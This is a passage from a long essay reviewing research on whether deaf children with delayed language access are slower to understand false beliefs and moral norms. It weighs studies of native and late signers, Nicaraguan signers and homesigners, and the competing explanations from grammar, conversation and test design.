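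However, games may be a poor guide to morality. *Developing an understanding of social norms and games* argues that the rules defining a game are not social norms, so protests about them are weak evidence of how children come to understand norms. That seems right for moral norms in particular, since a child can know how the block should go into the gutter without caring about anyone. The paper also supports the rival view by arguing that a practical sense of norms starts to develop in the first year. It argues that children comply because of emotional engagement, nonverbal agreement and conversation, and only conversation needs language.

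Studies of how children distinguish moral rules from conventions test moral judgment more directly. Researchers ask children whether it would be all right to hit someone, or to eat a snack standing up, if there were no rule against it or if a teacher allowed it. Preschoolers tend to say that conventions can change but that hitting would still be wrong. In a draft, LaCroix writes that children begin to make this distinction at about three and make it more firmly by four. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* discusses challenges to the test from other cultures and from less typical offenses, so the test may not reliably identify moral judgments everywhere.

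### One timetable, two readings

LaCroix uses the same timetable to support his own claim. In his draft, he accepts that children help others at 14 months and show empathy by two. But he observes that they make firm moral judgments and begin to feel obliged only at around three, and that their moral behavior grows more complex as their language does. On this reading, the behavior before three that the rival view cites is a precursor to morality, which begins with language.

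Some of this parallel comes from how researchers measure morality. Interviews about hitting work only with children who can answer questions. In the daxing study, the strict measure counted a protest only if the child used words for what is right or wrong, so a child who had the thought but lacked the words scored nothing. When Rakoczy and colleagues also counted plain orders, such as "Take the stick!", the difference between two-year-olds and three-year-olds was no longer significant. Orders also require words, so this measure would still miss a child who has none.

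The parallel may not be entirely an artifact, though. Talking about rules may well help children understand them, or caring about joining in may give children more reason to learn to talk. Or neither may cause the other, and both may depend on a growing ability to share knowledge and goals. Tomasello's account suggests this last possibility, which would produce the timetable LaCroix describes.

Studying more hearing children of different ages won't settle whether moral concern depends on language, because vocabulary and the sense of fairness both grow between ages one and four, along with nearly everything else about a child. Comparing children of the same age is better, but a three-year-old who talks unusually well may also think more quickly or have parents who explain more.

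Delayed access to language makes it possible to study the effects of language separately from those of age. A deaf five-year-old who has just begun to learn a signed language has had five years of meals, games, quarrels and hugs, but may have less language than a hearing toddler. The two views lead to different predictions about such a child if family life has otherwise been ordinary.

| | If understanding norms depends on language | If it grows out of shared activity |
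|---|---|---|
| Before the child has a language | The child helps and comforts, but does not treat actions as wrong | The child objects to wrong actions at about the usual age, using gestures |
| Soon after language begins | Understanding of norms appears, however old the child is | The child can explain a sense of right and wrong that was already there |
| In native signers | Understanding appears at the usual age | Understanding appears at the usual age |

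The two views agree about helping, as the first row shows, so a deaf toddler who fetches a dropped marker would not refute LaCroix. He would find it much harder to explain a deaf child without language who stops one cousin from cheating a younger one. Both views make the same prediction for native signers, because neither gives hearing itself a role.

A delay in understanding norms would be less decisive than it looks in the table. Children who cannot follow their family's conversations are also left out of some family activities, because people arrange games and explain quarrels by talking. Tomasello could therefore attribute the delay to the missing shared activity, while LaCroix could attribute it to the missing language. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to measure how much the children take part in family life as well as when they acquired a language.

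They would also need a test that does not depend on words, and the daxing study contains part of one. In its warm-up tasks, Rakoczy and colleagues gave children credit for pointing to an object Max had forgotten or handing it to him. A deaf child could similarly correct a mistake in the main game by pushing the board flat and giving Max the bat. The adult would have to teach the game without speech and show, without relying on an invented verb, that tipping the board is a mistake.

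## How delayed language affects the understanding of other people's beliefs

Psychologists have tested deaf children's understanding of beliefs since 1995, usually with the story of Sally's marble or a similar one. The results matter for learning values because a child who cannot tell theft from an honest mistake may draw the wrong lesson from either. They also bear on LaCroix's claim that people understand one another because they can talk.

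### The first studies

In the first published study, the psychologists Candida Peterson and Michael Siegal tested 26 severely or profoundly deaf Australian children aged 8 to 13, all signers from hearing homes. Each child went through the Sally story twice and had to answer correctly both times, because a child who guesses between the basket and the box will be right half the time. Only 35% passed, although most hearing children pass at four or five.

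Five years later, *Insights into Theory of Mind from Deafness and Autism* (Peterson and Siegal, 2000) compared this result with ten others from Australia, France, Britain and the United States. The lowest pass rate for a whole sample was 28%, in Scotland, and the highest was 70%, in England. The English figure is generous because it includes children who failed the control questions, which check whether a child has followed the story.

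Native signers did far better. In an Australian study from 1997, 89% of them passed, compared with 46% of signers from hearing homes. In France, native signers who were about five on average outperformed deaf children from hearing homes who were about two years older. Since all these children were deaf, deafness alone cannot explain the gap.

Peterson and Siegal also checked whether the children just had trouble keeping an outdated situation in mind. In 1998 they took an instant photograph of a scene, changed the scene while the picture was developing, and asked the children what the picture would show. The task resembles Sally's story, with a camera in place of Sally. Signing children from hearing homes did better on questions about the photograph than on questions about beliefs, so they seemed to have trouble with minds in particular.

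### Tests with pictures

Late signers might still fail because they do not understand the question. Woolfe, Want and Siegal (2002), in *Signposts to Development*, tried to reduce this problem by using pictures. They tested 40 late signers and 20 native signers aged four to eight, and 40 hearing children aged three and four. A deaf man who had signed BSL from birth tested all the deaf children.

In one picture, a boy is fishing, and a flap painted with reeds hides the end of his line. The child covers the boy with one hand, to stress that he cannot see, and lifts the flap to find a boot on the hook. The child then sees the boy with an empty thought bubble, beside four pictures that include a fish and a boot. To pass, the child has to point to the fish to show what the boy is thinking of and to the boot to show what is really there. Each child did two tasks like this and two control tasks in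 which the character's belief was true.

| Group | Children scored | Average age | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native signers | 19 | 5 years 11 months | 1.42 |
| Late signers | 32 | 6 years 10 months | 0.34 |
| Hearing four-year-olds | 20 | 4 years 4 months | 1.30 |
| Hearing three-year-olds | 20 | 3 years 7 months | 0.35 |

The late signers were nearly seven on average but scored like hearing three-year-olds. The pictures do not seem to have made the task unusually hard, because another 40 hearing children did about equally well on the picture tasks and on standard false-belief tasks.

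Woolfe and colleagues then compared the 12 late signers and 12 native signers whose scores on a test of BSL grammar fell in the same middle range. The late signers were about a year older, but together they gave only two correct answers out of 24, while the native signers gave 19. The children's understanding of BSL grammar at the time of the test therefore cannot account for the whole gap, and something about their earlier years seems to have mattered too.

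In a second study, Woolfe and colleagues retested 39 of the same deaf children. All of them passed a photograph task like Peterson and Siegal's, so general confusion probably doesn't explain the late signers' trouble with beliefs. The children also sorted cards by color or shape while the rule changed, which tests whether a child can shift attention. On the card task, native signers averaged 9.1 out of 10 and late signers 8.5, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This result is less informative than the photograph result, because both groups scored so close to perfect that the task might have missed a real difference in attention.

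We can probably learn little from this research about the most deprived children. Woolfe and colleagues left eight late signers out of their analysis because those children had very little BSL or did not understand how the BSL test worked. The remaining children had all learned a fair amount of language by the time they took part.

Schick and colleagues (2007) tested a much larger group, 176 deaf children aged three to eight, some of whom used ASL and some spoken English. Deaf children of deaf parents did as well as hearing children of the same age. Those with hearing parents were behind whether they signed or spoke, so the delay is not limited to children who learn to sign late. The delay also appears on tasks that need very little language. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* takes this as a sign that children need language to develop an understanding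 of other people's beliefs, not just to follow the test, though researchers still dispute this.

### Results across 97 studies

By 2025, Martín and colleagues had reviewed 97 studies, 88 of which compared deaf people with hearing people. Hearing people did better in 57 of these, and the other 31 had mixed results or no significant difference.

More than half of the 31 studies involved people with early access to a language. In ten, deaf participants whose deaf parents signed did as well as hearing people of the same age. In eight, so did children who had received cochlear implants early, usually before the age of two or three. The remaining 13 looked at other ages or kinds of schooling, or did not establish why their deaf participants had done well.

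Children with implants usually have hearing parents and learn to speak. If they keep up with hearing children, then a deaf child does not need deaf parents or a signed language to understand beliefs at the usual age. Another 13 studies compared deaf people from hearing families with one another, and found that those who got access to speech or signing early did better than those who got it late. This helps separate the effect of early language from the effect of having deaf parents. But families who arrange an implant early may also differ from other families, for example in how much money they have or how much they know about deafness.

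Early signing at home does not always prevent a delay. Martín and colleagues found mixed results for deaf children whose hearing parents had learned to sign, and one of the studies they reviewed found no significant link between how well the parents signed and how well their children did. Woolfe and colleagues mention an eight-year-old who failed their tasks although everyone in the family was learning BSL. The parents in such families are beginners, so their children may see a lot of signing but little conversation about what people think.

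Martín and colleagues rated nearly half of the 97 studies as having a high risk of bias and only 21% as having a low risk. Only two studies checked that hearing devices were working before testing children in spoken language, so some children may have failed because they misheard, which would exaggerate the gap. A study with a dozen participants can also easily miss a real difference, and so can a test that is too hard for everyone. Few studies found a difference on the harder tasks about what one person thinks another believes, but that was partly because hearing participants also did badly.

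Counting studies also gives a sample of 12 the same weight as one of 176, so the split of 57 to 31 doesn't measure how large the delay is. Children with early access to language usually keep up, whether they sign or speak, while children with late access usually fall behind. This pattern is more convincing than the count because only an unusual combination of flaws in the studies would produce it.

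### Whether the gap closes

Late access to language could delay children's understanding of false beliefs or cause a lasting difficulty with it. Russell, Hosie and colleagues (1998), in *The development of theory of mind in deaf children*, gave a false-belief test to 32 Scottish deaf children and teenagers, nearly all from hearing families. About 17% of those around six passed, 10% of those around ten and 60% of those around fifteen. They concluded that deaf children who grow up surrounded by speech develop an understanding of belief late. But 40% of the oldest group still failed a test that most hearing children pass before they start school. The study also compared different children at each age, with only about ten in each group, so it cannot show how any one child developed.

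Children who become fluent after a shorter delay seem to catch up on false-belief tasks. Richardson, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced neural selectivity for mental states in deaf children*, tested 33 fluent signers of ASL aged 4 to 12. Twelve had first seen ASL between the ages of three months and seven years, and the other 21 had seen it from birth. For stories told in ASL, the delayed signers answered 80% of the false-belief questions correctly and the native signers 82%. With pictures, the figures were 52% and 61%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

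The delayed signers did worse on the ASL test as a whole, which also covered lies, sarcasm and moral judgments, and the later they had started to sign, the worse they did. On the moral questions, they answered 70% correctly and native signers 91%. But when the moral questions used pictures, the two groups did about equally well (74% and 73%). The results suggest only tentatively that even a short delay may affect some moral judgments, because the breakdown by type of question was exploratory and the sample was small.

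### Brain scans of delayed signers

Richardson and colleagues also wanted to know whether delayed language affects how children think about minds or only how well they do on tests. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which estimates activity in each part of the brain from changes in blood oxygen. In the scanner, participants watched a woman or man tell short stories in ASL. Each story described physical events, people's appearance or relationships, or what people believed, wanted or felt.

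The main region of interest was the right temporoparietal junction, an area above and behind the right ear. In adults, it responds strongly to stories about what someone thinks and much less to other facts about people, such as which team they play for. In young children it responds strongly to both, and it becomes more selective as they grow up. Richardson and colleagues measured this selectivity with a simple formula, in which each word stands for the strength of the response to that kind of story:

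selectivity = 100 × (mental − social) ÷ (mental − physical)

A score of 100 means the region responds no more to stories about people's appearance and relationships than to stories about physical events. A score of 0 means it responds to them as strongly as to stories about thoughts. Native signers averaged 55 and delayed signers 25. The delayed signers' brains responded normally to the stories about thoughts, which suggests they understood those stories. Their scores were lower because the region responded more strongly to the stories about appearance and relationships, as it does in younger hearing children.

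This fits the idea that early language helps shape how the brain deals with other minds, but the evidence is limited. Even after four years of looking for participants, the researchers had usable scans from only eight of the twelve delayed signers for this comparison. Children's selectivity scores did not predict how well they did on the tests of understanding. Richardson and colleagues found no difference between the groups when the children watched a film without language. They also found no difference between 16 adults who had learned ASL late and 20 adult native signers. Most of the late learners had fairly short delays, so although the result suggests that the brain can catch up after a short delay, it provides little evidence about long ones.

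### Starting to sign after the age of ten

The best evidence on long delays comes from Nicaragua. Until the late 1970s, deaf Nicaraguans had no common signed language, and most grew up among hearing people who did not sign. Then new schools brought many deaf children together, and the pupils began to create Nicaraguan Sign Language. Younger pupils learned it from older ones and made it richer. Deaf Nicaraguans have since started learning it at all ages, and some never learn it.

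In *Nicaraguan Sign Language and Theory of Mind* (2006), Morgan and Kegl tested 22 signers at a school in Bluefields, using the pictures of the fishing boy and three similar scenes. Half had started to learn Nicaraguan Sign Language between the ages of 5 and 10, and half between 12 and 33. They all had hearing parents, so having deaf parents cannot explain any difference between the groups. Ten of the 11 early learners passed but only four of the 11 late learners did, even though the late learners were ten years older on average.

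How long people had been signing did not predict whether they passed. One person who started at 12 failed after 14 years. Morgan and Kegl conclude that going without language until about ten can cause long-lasting trouble with false beliefs. That may be true of many people, but not of everyone, since three of the four late learners who passed had started at 14 and the fourth at 29. With so few participants, nobody can say whether there is a cut-off near ten or a gradual decline. Morgan and Kegl also had no standard test of how well people knew the language, so some of those who failed may have had weaker language than their teachers thought.

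Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language promotes false-belief understanding*, compared two groups of signers of Nicaraguan Sign Language. The first group of pupils had created an early form of the language, and the younger group had learned a richer form from them. Both groups had joined the signing community before the age of six, so they differed less in starting age than in the language available to learn. The first group used fewer verbs such as "think" and "know" when they described videos they had watched.

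In the test that Scientific American describes, participants saw a series of pictures in which one boy moves a toy while another is out of the room. They then chose between two final pictures, which showed the second boy looking for the toy either where he had left it or where it was now. The younger signers chose correctly more often, even though the older ones had spent about ten more years observing people. When Pyers and Senghas repeated the test two years later, some of the older signers did better, and their language had also improved.

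This study is stronger evidence than a comparison of different people because it follows the same adults as their language grows. It also suggests that adults can still learn to reason about false beliefs. It does not quite prove that language caused the change, since other parts of the adults' lives may also have changed, and they had seen this kind of test before. Pyers is more confident. In the Association for Psychological Science's article *The Social Mind, Language, and Other Human Tricks*, she calls language a prerequisite for understanding false beliefs and says that social experience alone is not enough.

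A later study casts some doubt on how much adults can improve. In *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, Gagne and Coppola (2017) tested six signers from the first group of pupils. Pyers had given five of them the same test about ten years earlier, and they had not improved since. Gagne and Coppola note that the gains in the two-year study also fell short of perfect scores and did not appear on every kind of task. Perhaps the signers who made those gains had learned to solve one kind of problem without acquiring a general understanding of belief. *Theory of mind deficits in language delayed deaf subjects* (2023) questions whether results from false-belief tasks show lasting deficits.

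### Adults who never had a full language

Gagne and Coppola mainly studied four Nicaraguan homesigners aged 26 to 35. These adults had between zero and one and a half years of schooling and ordinary social lives among hearing relatives, friends and neighbors. For comparison, Gagne and Coppola tested the six first-generation signers and eight hearing Spanish speakers with little or no schooling.

Instead of using stories, the experimenters let each participant form a false belief first. They offered three plates, with one, two and four cookies, and asked which was best. Everyone chose the plate with four, then tried one of its cookies and discovered that all four were fake. Another person who had seen none of this then came in. The participant had to predict which plate the newcomer would choose, and earned a little money for being right. The correct prediction was the plate with four cookies,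 which still looked best to anyone who did not know they were fake. A second task used a matchbox that contained a key. Participants had to predict whether a newcomer would use the matchbox with something that can be lit, such as a candle, or with a lock.

| Group | Tested | Passed with cookies | Passed with matchbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homesigners | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| First-generation signers | 6 | 3 | 1 |
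| Hearing adults with little schooling | 8 | 4 | 3 |

All four homesigners predicted that the newcomer would choose the two real cookies, as if the newcomer already knew about the fakes. Nobody in any group predicted the plate with one cookie, so the homesigners were not guessing. They had also shown in practice rounds with stickers that they understood the game. Gagne and Coppola conclude that people without a shared language do not learn to understand false beliefs from a lifetime of watching others.

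The homesigners' failures are weaker evidence for this conclusion than they first appear. Half of the hearing adults also failed the cookie task, and more than half failed the matchbox task, although they had spoken Spanish all their lives. If the four passes on the cookie task had been distributed at random among the homesigners and hearing adults, all four would have gone to hearing adults about one time in seven. Schooling may also matter, since the homesigners lacked an education as well as a full language. Gagne and Coppola also raise the possibility that deaf people are used to not knowing things that hearing people know. A homesigner might then expect a hearing newcomer to know about the cookies somehow.

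The hearing adults' results are also a reason for researchers to be careful about drawing conclusions about values from these tasks. Half of these farm workers and food sellers failed the cookie task, but few people would infer that they do not know what their neighbors approve of. If failing the task is poor evidence about a hearing adult's values, it is also poor evidence about a homesigner's.

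### Wants, feelings and temptation

Understanding false beliefs is only one part of understanding people, and delayed language seems to affect simpler parts much less. In the English study with the 70% pass rate, every child correctly answered questions about what a character wanted. Martín and colleagues report that six of the ten studies of emotion recognition found no difference between deaf and hearing people. Even the homesigners, sitting opposite an experimenter with two pictures back to back between them, could all identify the one the experimenter saw. They did about as well as the other adults at working out which side of a toy truck the experimenter was looking at, and they made no errors on a photograph task.

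These abilities may be enough for a good deal of moral learning. A child who can see that her brother wants the last piece of bread, and that he is upset when she takes it, has much of what she needs to learn to share. She does not need to understand false beliefs to do this. Understanding them matters more when she judges lies, accidents and broken promises, since a person who breaks a promise may have believed that the other person had cancelled it.

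LaCroix's claim was specifically about intentions, and researchers have hardly tested how well deaf children understand them. Martín and colleagues call this a major gap. The gap matters because telling whether someone meant to do harm is central to moral judgment, and because hearing children begin to understand goals and intentions by about 18 months, long before they pass false-belief tasks.

More advanced abilities may be more vulnerable to delayed language. The review *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* describes research in which deaf young adults did worse than hearing ones at understanding sarcasm and double bluffs. The few native signers did no better than the other deaf participants, which does not fit well with late language being the cause. But according to the review, the groups also differed on the control questions, and the test was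 probably written, so some participants may have had trouble with the English.

Morgan and Kegl gave their 22 signers a second task and found a similar division between what late learners understood and what they missed. The signers watched a short wordless cartoon and retold it. In it, Mr Koumal sees a rich woman drop a bundle of banknotes and leave without noticing. He turns into a devil, who imagines spending the money, and an angel, who tries to resist temptation and thinks about giving it back. While he argues with himself, a beggar takes the money. Morgan and Kegl counted how many of eight thoughts, wishes and other states of mind each person described. Early learners averaged 6.5 and late learners 5.6, a difference that was not statistically significant.

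Of the eight people who had failed the false-belief task, five described six or seven of these states. They could usually say that Mr Koumal was in doubt, wanted the money or came to a decision. But only three of the eight mentioned that the woman did not know she had dropped the money, and only two mentioned the beggar's deception. So people who learn a language very late and fail false-belief tasks may still be able to follow a struggle between temptation and conscience. All eight had been signing for at least two years when they retold the story, so their retellings cannot show what they understood before they had a language. The retellings also cannot show whether they would have given the money back themselves.

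## Whether grammar, conversation or the test itself explains the delay

Deaf children's delay in understanding false beliefs supports LaCroix's argument only if a lack of language causes it. A child who gets a language late also misses conversations, often has trouble sharing attention with her parents, and may take tests she can't easily follow. Any of these could lower her score, and some would support LaCroix's argument much less than others.

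### A false statement inside a true one

The psychologists Jill and Peter de Villiers think the children lack a piece of grammar called the complement, the clause that follows verbs such as "say", "think" and "believe". Complements let a speaker put a false statement inside a true one. In *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning*, they point out that "Miriam said that she baked the bread" can be true even if Miriam has never baked anything, but "Miriam relaxed after she baked the bread" cannot. A picture needs something like a thought bubble to do the same. Without one, a drawing of Sally's marble in the basket just shows a marble in a basket.

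Children may learn the structure from arguments about what people have said. When a father complains that his daughter said she had fed the dog but didn't, she can check both claims, because she remembers what she said and can see the empty bowl. Later she can use the same structure with "think" to talk about thoughts, which nobody can see.

Three-year-olds struggle with these sentences even when the question is not about thoughts. An experimenter tells them that a woman said she had found her slipper, but that it was really a mouse, and asks what the woman said she had found. They answer "mouse", although they have just heard the right answer. Four- and five-year-olds say "slipper". In 2002 Jill de Villiers and Jennie Pyers followed 28 preschoolers for a year and found that they mastered complements before they understood false beliefs, the reverse of what the researchers had expected.

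The 2025 study was much larger, following 258 children at preschools in low-income parts of Texas and Florida. The children were about four and a half at the start of the school year and just over five at the end. Both times, they answered 14 questions about false beliefs and took tests of vocabulary, grammar and complements. They also played a game in which they had to obey a nice bird and ignore a naughty dragon. The game measures inhibitory control, the ability to hold back a tempting response. A child needs it in the Sally task to avoid pointing to where the marble really is.

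At the end of the year, the language tests explained about 13% of the variation in false-belief scores beyond what age, earlier false-belief scores and several other factors explained. The bird and dragon game added less than 1%, partly because most children were nearly perfect at it by then. Of the language measures, complements were the best predictor. But among scores from the start of the year, vocabulary predicted end-of-year false-belief scores better than complements did. The results show that complements and false-belief understanding grow together, but they don't clearly show that the grammar comes first.

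Cantonese, which has almost no visible markers of complements, is another problem for the grammar account. In a large study in Hong Kong, children did poorly on the complement test even at six, and mastering it did not seem to be a prerequisite for understanding false beliefs. Cantonese also has verbs that distinguish true from false beliefs, which may serve the same purpose as complements. If so, children need some way of marking a thought as false, but it doesn't have to be a particular kind of clause.

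Training studies are better evidence of causes than correlations are. In 2003 Heidemarie Lohmann and Michael Tomasello gave three-year-olds different kinds of training. Some practised complement sentences. Others looked at objects that resembled something else while an adult, without using such sentences, talked about what the objects seemed to be and what they really were. Both groups got better at false-belief tasks, and children who received both kinds of training improved most. Those who saw the objects without this talk did not improve. De Villiers and de Villiers do not regard this as conclusive evidence for a specific effect of complements, although they find some later training studies convincing. The 2003 study suggests that talk can help children understand false beliefs with or without complements. But all the children in it already had about three years of language, so their progress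 is weak evidence about a child who has none.

Training on complements also seems to help deaf children. Meristo and Surian's *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* describes an American study in which none of the children passed a false-belief task before training and 8 of 12 passed afterward. The children had practised sentences such as "She thinks that it is a shoe", so practice in talking about thoughts, rather than the grammar, may explain the improvement. A French study with 21 children avoided this problem by using only verbs of communication, and the children still improved at understanding other people's minds.

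### Talk about what people think

Peterson and Siegal proposed that deaf children with hearing parents are delayed because they miss conversations about what people think. On this view, grammar matters less than having someone explain, for example, that Grandma went to the wrong station because she thought the train left from there.

In 2006 Mary Pat Moeller and Brenda Schick found that deaf children tended to do better on theory of mind when their hearing mothers talked more about mental states. They concluded that some proficiency in language seems to be necessary for theory of mind. But the correlation doesn't show which came first, since a mother may also talk more about thoughts to a child who already understands them.

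*Environment and language experience in deaf children's theory of mind development* (Morgan, Meristo and Hjelmquist) describes research from 2014 in which hearing parents in England and Sweden talked about pictures with children aged 17 to 35 months. Parents of hearing children used words such as "think", "know" and "remember" more often than parents of deaf children did. Hearing children and their parents were also more likely to respond to what the other had just said. But the two groups of parents mentioned wants and feelings about equally often. This fits the pattern in older deaf children, who usually understand wants and many emotions well but have trouble with beliefs.

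Three families had twins, one deaf and one hearing. The parents talked about thoughts with the hearing twin as much as other parents do, but with the deaf twin they mostly named things and described their colors and sizes. These parents clearly knew how to talk about thoughts, so the difference lay in how they spoke to a deaf child. Three families is a very small sample, and Morgan has not published these results in full.

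Even with hearing children, only 2–5% of the interactions concerned thoughts or knowledge. Morgan and colleagues infer that a small amount of such talk is enough, which would be good news for parents who are just learning to sign. But such talk may instead be too rare to explain such a large delay, and parents who talk about thoughts may also do something else that helps.

The grammar and conversation accounts may describe two parts of one process. An Australian study followed 91 hearing children for a year and measured how much their mothers talked about mental states. This talk predicted how well the children understood complements, which predicted how well they understood false beliefs. The mothers' talk had no separate effect on false-belief understanding. Perhaps talk about the mind helps because it contains many complements. De Villiers and de Villiers warn that the sample was small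 for so many variables.

Grammar is a weaker explanation for the results from two kinds of Estonian school. Bilingual schools taught in Estonian Sign Language and spoken Estonian, while speech-based schools taught mainly through speech and lipreading. The native signers at both had signed with their deaf parents since birth, and their teachers considered them fluent. On eight tasks about beliefs and other states of mind, the 11 at the bilingual schools averaged 6.6, the same as hearing children, while the 13 at the speech-based schools averaged 4.5. The groups were small, and children were not randomly assigned to schools. Still, the result suggests that an early first language is not enough to prevent a delay if a child spends years in classrooms where conversation is hard to follow.

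Talk about thoughts can also help children who are already behind. In 2013 Henry Wellman and Candida Peterson gave deaf children of hearing parents six weeks of lessons with thought bubbles. The children's average false-belief score rose from 1.2 to 2.1 out of 3, while control groups hardly improved. Much like a complement in a sentence, a thought bubble separates what someone thinks from what is true. However, the lessons also got children to talk about thoughts, so they don't show that pictures would work without language.

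### Shared attention and company

A parent and child need to attend to the same thing before they can talk about it. When a deaf child looks away, deaf mothers manage this partly by waiting for the child to look back before responding. In a study that Morgan and colleagues cite, deaf mothers did this 70% of the time and hearing mothers 16%. At 18 months, deaf children with deaf parents spend as much time in shared attention as hearing children with hearing parents, but deaf children with hearing parents spend less.

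These early differences might affect children before they know much grammar. In 2012 Meristo, Morgan and others showed two-year-olds a cartoon in which a cat chased a mouse through a Y-shaped tunnel with a box at each exit. The mouse hid in one box while the cat watched, then moved to the other while the cat was away. When the cat went back into the tunnel, all ten hearing children looked first at the exit where the cat would expect to find the mouse. None of the ten deaf children did, although most looked at the correct exit when the cat had a true belief. Hearing children of this age have not mastered complements either, so knowing them cannot explain the difference.

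But the cartoon result is weak evidence, because other laboratories have often failed to replicate results from tests of where young children look. If it held up in a larger study, it would support an early role for shared attention or conversation.

Children who grew up in neglectful institutions offer a contrast, because they could hear a language but had little care or company. In 2008 Emma Colvert and colleagues reported that, at age 11, children whom British families had adopted from Romanian institutions did worse on a test of theory of mind than children adopted within Britain. Early neglect can apparently hold back the understanding of other minds even in children who can hear speech. But staff in such institutions talked to children very little, so the adoptees had missed conversation as well as affection, and many had also been malnourished.

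Deaf children in affectionate hearing homes have care and company but miss much of the conversation around them, and many are late to understand false beliefs. Company alone therefore doesn't seem to be enough for children to develop this understanding at the usual age. The Romanian adoptees do not show whether conversation would be enough without good care, since they had little of either.

### Self-control and causes of deafness

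Deaf children who get a language late may also fail false-belief tests for reasons largely unrelated to understanding minds. Executive function, which includes inhibitory control and working memory, helps a child keep track of a story and resist the obvious answer. Meristo and Surian report that native signers do as well as hearing children on many executive function tests, while other deaf signers have often done worse. Late signers could therefore know where Sally thinks the object is and still point to the box where it really is.

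This probably explains at most part of the delay. In a 2012 study by Peter and Jill de Villiers, deaf children who spoke rather than signed matched hearing children on tests of executive function but were behind on false-belief tasks, even when these needed few words. They also did as well as hearing children at games that involved deception. Inhibitory control was among the best predictors of success at deception, while mastery of complements was the best predictor of understanding false beliefs. A child may learn to hide a sticker from a rival by following a simple rule, without thinking about what the rival believes.

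Another possibility is that whatever made some children deaf also affected their brains. Meristo and Surian take this idea from research on blindness. A 2014 study found delays in theory of mind among children who were blind because of damage to the retina or optic tract, but not among those whose blindness came from problems in other parts of the eye. Nobody has made the same comparison with deaf children. Native signers are less likely to have other medical conditions, so this might explain why they do better. It doesn't explain as well why children from hearing families do better if they get a language early than if they get one late, or why a few weeks of training can raise scores.

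### Failed tests and ordinary lives

The philosopher Endre Begby thinks researchers should doubt the tests before they doubt the people who fail them. In *Theory of mind deficits in language delayed deaf subjects*, he points out that psychologists describe theory of mind as essential for communication and mature relationships, yet report that deaf people who fail false-belief tasks have ordinary friendships and family lives. He argues that either theory of mind isn't essential for these things, or these people have one and the tests fail to detect it.

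Begby contrasts homesigners with autistic people. Autistic people who fail false-belief tasks often have difficulty with everyday communication too, so their test results fit the other evidence. Homesigners, however, communicate very skilfully. They make sure they have eye contact before they gesture, take turns, and repeat or change a gesture when the other person does not understand. Begby doubts anyone could do this without a sense of what other people believe.

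This argument is strong against the claim that deaf people with late language cannot understand other minds, but weaker against the claim that they have trouble with false beliefs in particular. A homesigner who repeats a gesture only has to notice that someone has not understood it. In Begby's own example, someone tells a friend who is looking for her glasses that she wasn't wearing them when she came back into the room. This requires noticing what the friend doesn't know, which is easier than working out what she wrongly believes. Even one-year-olds point out things that an adult has missed. A homesigner who hid a birthday present and then laid a false trail would be a better example for Begby, though even that might depend on a simple rule.

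Begby also suspects that the studies agree less than they seem to. For example, most of Peterson and Siegal's signers failed, but nearly all of Morgan and Kegl's early learners in Nicaragua passed, although both groups had learned to sign late. These results may be compatible, because the Nicaraguan group was older and took a test with pictures. Begby has a better example in a 2019 study, in which Gagne and others found no correlation between false-belief scores and the age at which people had first seen a signed language. If the age at first language matters as much as Morgan and Kegl think, Gagne and others should have found a correlation, unless their study was too small.

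Research that Meristo and Surian describe also supports Begby, and it doesn't rely on casual observation. Deaf children aged 5 to 12 failed standard false-belief tasks but could explain why someone had acted on a mistaken belief. They might not predict that Sally would look in the basket, but once they saw her do it, they could say that she thought the marble was there. Explaining an action may be easier because the child has seen what Sally did and doesn't have to ignore where the marble really is. But a child with no idea of false belief would be unable to give such an explanation.

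### Better tests

If poor communication during testing causes the failures, children should do better when a fluent signer presents the tasks. Jones, Gutierrez and Ludlow, in *Confronting the language barrier* (2015), filmed a hearing native signer presenting each story, so that children did not have to look back and forth between an experimenter and an interpreter. They made versions in British Sign Language, spoken English and Sign Supported English, which combines speech with signs in English word order. All 27 deaf children had hearing parents and used hearing aids or cochlear implants. The tasks included the story of the moved marble and one in which a sweet tube turned out to contain a crayon. In a harder task, children had to work out where a boy thought a girl had gone to buy ice cream.

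| Group | Average age | Moved object, out of 2 | Unexpected contents, out of 2 | Passed the harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 deaf children | 9 years | 1.59 | 1.41 | 1 |
| 23 hearing children of similar age | 8 years 8 months | 1.87 | 1.96 | 16 |
| 23 younger hearing children | 5 years 2 months | 1.35 | 1.43 | 3 |

The deaf children did fairly well when an object had moved, and the gap between them and hearing children their age could have been due to chance. But they were clearly behind on the other two tasks and scored much like five-year-olds. Jones and colleagues think the native signer helped, because deaf children in several earlier studies had done worse than preschoolers. That is plausible, but they didn't test a similar group through an interpreter for comparison. All but two of the deaf children watched the stories in Sign Supported English, which is not a full language,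 so some may still have missed details.

Removing the words from a false-belief task doesn't seem to help deaf children pass it either. Meristo, Surian and Strid (2024), in *False belief understanding in deaf children*, gave children with cochlear implants a spoken false-belief task and a wordless one in which they chose the last picture in a story. On the spoken task, 6 of 10 children got all three questions right, compared with 3 of 12 on the picture task. If words were the main obstacle, the children should have done better with pictures. Meristo and colleagues suggest that a spoken story helps these children notice what matters. But only 5 of 18 hearing children got all three picture stories right, so the picture task may have been hard for everyone.

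Some of the faults that Meristo and Surian find in other studies could exaggerate the delay, and others could hide it. In a Swedish study, children with implants got between 21% and 42% of false-belief questions right, while hearing children got 96%. But the researchers gave no points to children who failed the control questions, so some may have scored low because they lost track of the story. An American study of children who received implants early found no significant gap, but children could pass by answering one question, without any check that they had followed the story. Correct guesses may have hidden a real difference.

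### College students who signed early

Marschark and colleagues (2019) found no sign that early language helped deaf young adults understand what others think, though it should still help at that age if it explains the delay. *Understanding theory of mind in deaf and hearing college students* compared 94 deaf students with 41 hearing ones. The deaf students had more trouble with sarcasm, with stories about what one person thinks another believes, and with double bluffs, where a habitual liar deceives someone by telling the truth. Among the deaf students, neither the age at which they had learned to sign nor how long they had used an implant predicted their scores.

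According to *The Interplay Between Theory of Mind and Social Emotional Functioning in Adolescents*, Marschark and colleagues think poor language is unlikely to explain the gap, because these students had the language skills to enter university. But trouble with written English may still account for some of it, and deaf students who rated their spoken language more highly understood sarcasm better. The gap on the double-bluff stories is harder to attribute to language, because deaf and hearing students did not differ significantly on the factual questions about those stories.

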